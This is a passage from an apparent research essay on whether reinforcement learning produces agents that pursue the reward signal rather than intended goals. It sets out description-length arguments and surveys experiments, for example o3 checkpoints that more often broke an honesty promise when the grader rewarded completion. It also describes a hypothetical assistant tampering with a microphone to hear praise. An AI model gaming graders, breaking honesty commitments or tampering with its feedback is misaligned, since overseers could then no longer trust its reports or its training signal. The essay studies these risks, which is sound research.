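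An agent could treat the score as evidence and still never consider that the score itself might be the goal, but Cohen thinks this would take an "enormous inductive bias". He accepts that narrow training can supply one, as it does for the agent that only plays chess.

Cohen's argument doesn't require a numerical reward among the agent's inputs, so it also answers part of Ngo's objection. He imagines an assistant whose user occasionally says "perfect, that's great". If the assistant uses those words to learn what the user wants, it could come to aim at hearing them, which it could do by interfering with the microphone.

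Turner had compared training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can act only on lives that have been lived. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it if it follows a proxy that fails there. However, this reply describes a model-based algorithm, which Turner's 2023 note excludes.

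Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that must learn new goals from feedback as they act, and weaker for a language model whose goal is written in the prompt. The prompt is also evidence about the goal, but a network that simply follows the instructions in the prompt needs no hypothesis about scores. Whether training produces that network or one that aims for a high score depends on which kind training favours when both earn the same reward.

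### What could play the part of the prior?

Neural networks may be somewhat biased toward simplicity by default. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* argues that they are, but its evidence comes from networks that classify inputs, not from agents that receive rewards.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) looks for something similar in an agent that learns to find cheese in a maze. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went directly to the cheese. As its regret fell in steps, the estimated complexity of its policy rose in steps. A learner that prefers simple rules should behave roughly this way, adopting more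 complex rules as evidence against crude substitutes builds up. But the complexity estimate, called the local learning coefficient, reflects how much the weights can vary without hurting performance, not the length of a program.

A network's patterns of thought at the start of reinforcement learning may matter more than simplicity. Reward depends only on the network's actions, so if two patterns of thought lead to equally good actions, the one that is more common at the start may come to dominate. The essay *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this possibility, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a trait completely absent at the start cannot become more common through selection. A network that never reasons about graders might therefore never begin to, even if the rule for doing so would take very few bits.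 The universal prior, by contrast, gives every program some weight, so a short hypothesis always has a chance.

### Many tasks and one rule

The version of the argument that best fits training relies on the variety of tasks. Suppose that training covers $N$ tasks. Any successful network needs the skills for all of them, so the bits for those skills cancel, as the shared world model did earlier. A network that pursues the intended goal of each task must also specify those goals, which takes $Nm$ bits if each goal takes $m$ bits. A network that pursues the score needs only one rule, "do what scores well here", which takes $s$ bits, including the bits for the concept of a grader and a procedure for working out what the current task's grader will check.

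The length gap in favour of the signal hypothesis is then $Nm - s$, so the single rule is shorter when

$$N > \frac{s}{m}.$$

Suppose that $m$ is 50 and $s$ is 2,000, so the signal rule is fifty times as long as the one in the satisfaction example. It is still the shorter option when there are more than 40 tasks, and at 1,000 tasks it is shorter by 48,000 bits. An agent willing to test the signal hypothesis even when it is up to 45 bits longer would start testing it only one task sooner, because each task changes the gap by 50 bits.

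The procedure may not determine everything the grader checks. If each task needs $r$ more bits to specify the rest, the single rule takes $s + Nr$ bits and the threshold becomes $s/(m-r)$. If $r$ is 30 bits, the threshold rises from 40 tasks to 100. If $r$ is as large as $m$, the single rule is never shorter.

Shared structure among the tasks can change the result much more. The table keeps $s$ at 2,000 bits and assumes the grader's standards can always be worked out, so $r$ is zero.

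| What the tasks have in common | Bits for the intended goals | Signal rule is shorter above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50N$ | 40 tasks |
| A 500-bit core, plus 5 bits for each task | $500 + 5N$ | 300 tasks |
| Written instructions, always graded correctly | $500$ | Never |
| Written instructions, misgraded in 1 task in 100 | $500 + 0.15N$ | 10,000 tasks |

In the third row, the intended rule is "do what the instructions ask". Like the signal rule, it covers every task, so adding tasks no longer favours the signal rule. Variety in training is therefore a reason to doubt that the agent learns a long list of separate habits, but not a reason to doubt that it learns to follow instructions. The last row assumes that each grading mistake adds 15 bits to the intended rule and that the signal rule predicts the mistakes. Variety then favours the signal rule again, but only because the grader is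 sometimes wrong.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar threshold without counting bits. In its mathematical model, a network sometimes reasons about reward before acting and sometimes acts directly, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skill, it comes to dominate once training includes enough environments. The model assumes that learning to do a task directly does not help the network do it by reasoning about reward, an assumption the essay calls probably unrealistic.

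The two thresholds grow differently as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls. In the essay's model, the number of environments needed rises along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot, so each thousandfold drop in probability multiplies the number by about the same factor. If the starting probability is instead $2^{-s}$, as a length prior would suggest, each thousandfold drop adds about 10 bits to $s$. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million then doubles the number of tasks needed, but the next thousandfold drop raises it by only half. An experiment that varied the starting probability could in principle distinguish these two patterns.

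A commenter on the essay wanted the model to include a penalty for acquiring skills. The model would then favor one general skill over many local ones because it would carry a smaller penalty, but it would disfavor reward-seeking if that were only added to local skills the network needed anyway. The description-length argument supplies this penalty. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

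### Experiments on language models

The two kinds of network are indistinguishable when the grader always rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on about 9,200 synthetic documents each. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one way of writing loops in code and that users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows whose preference the model follows.

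The documents had to put the grader in conflict with someone else because, in early trials with a single authority, models reasoned that if one authority wanted something, the others probably did too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

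One experiment tested checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among the other authorities changed little. In another test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise of honesty.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
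|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues measure which rule a model follows, not how many bits the rule takes. Description length could help explain the rise during o3's training, but not on its own, because further rewards would leave the odds between the two rules unchanged if the grader never made mistakes and the tasks stayed the same. A rise therefore suggests grading errors, a growing variety of tasks, or a training process that does not behave like Bayes' rule. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right. It also does not show whether the models would tamper with a score, since a model can follow a grader's preferences without tampering.

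*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A narrower range of tasks or a more accurate grader might explain the difference. But because $s$ and $m$ are unmeasured, the description-length argument could fit either result.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, addresses the effect of variety more directly. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in a trait's frequency during training into the pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The many-tasks calculation predicts a shift in the same direction whenever the intended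 goals need separate rules. But the framework tracks the frequency of traits, so confirming its prediction would not show that networks tend to learn shorter rules. A test of description length would have to compare strategies that earn the same reward and work equally well across environments but differ in length.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment in which the policy was a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. Reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and the trait being studied had no effect on reward. The trait still became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. Because the table has a separate entry for every action, it contains no general rule to shorten, so a preference for short programs cannot explain the change.
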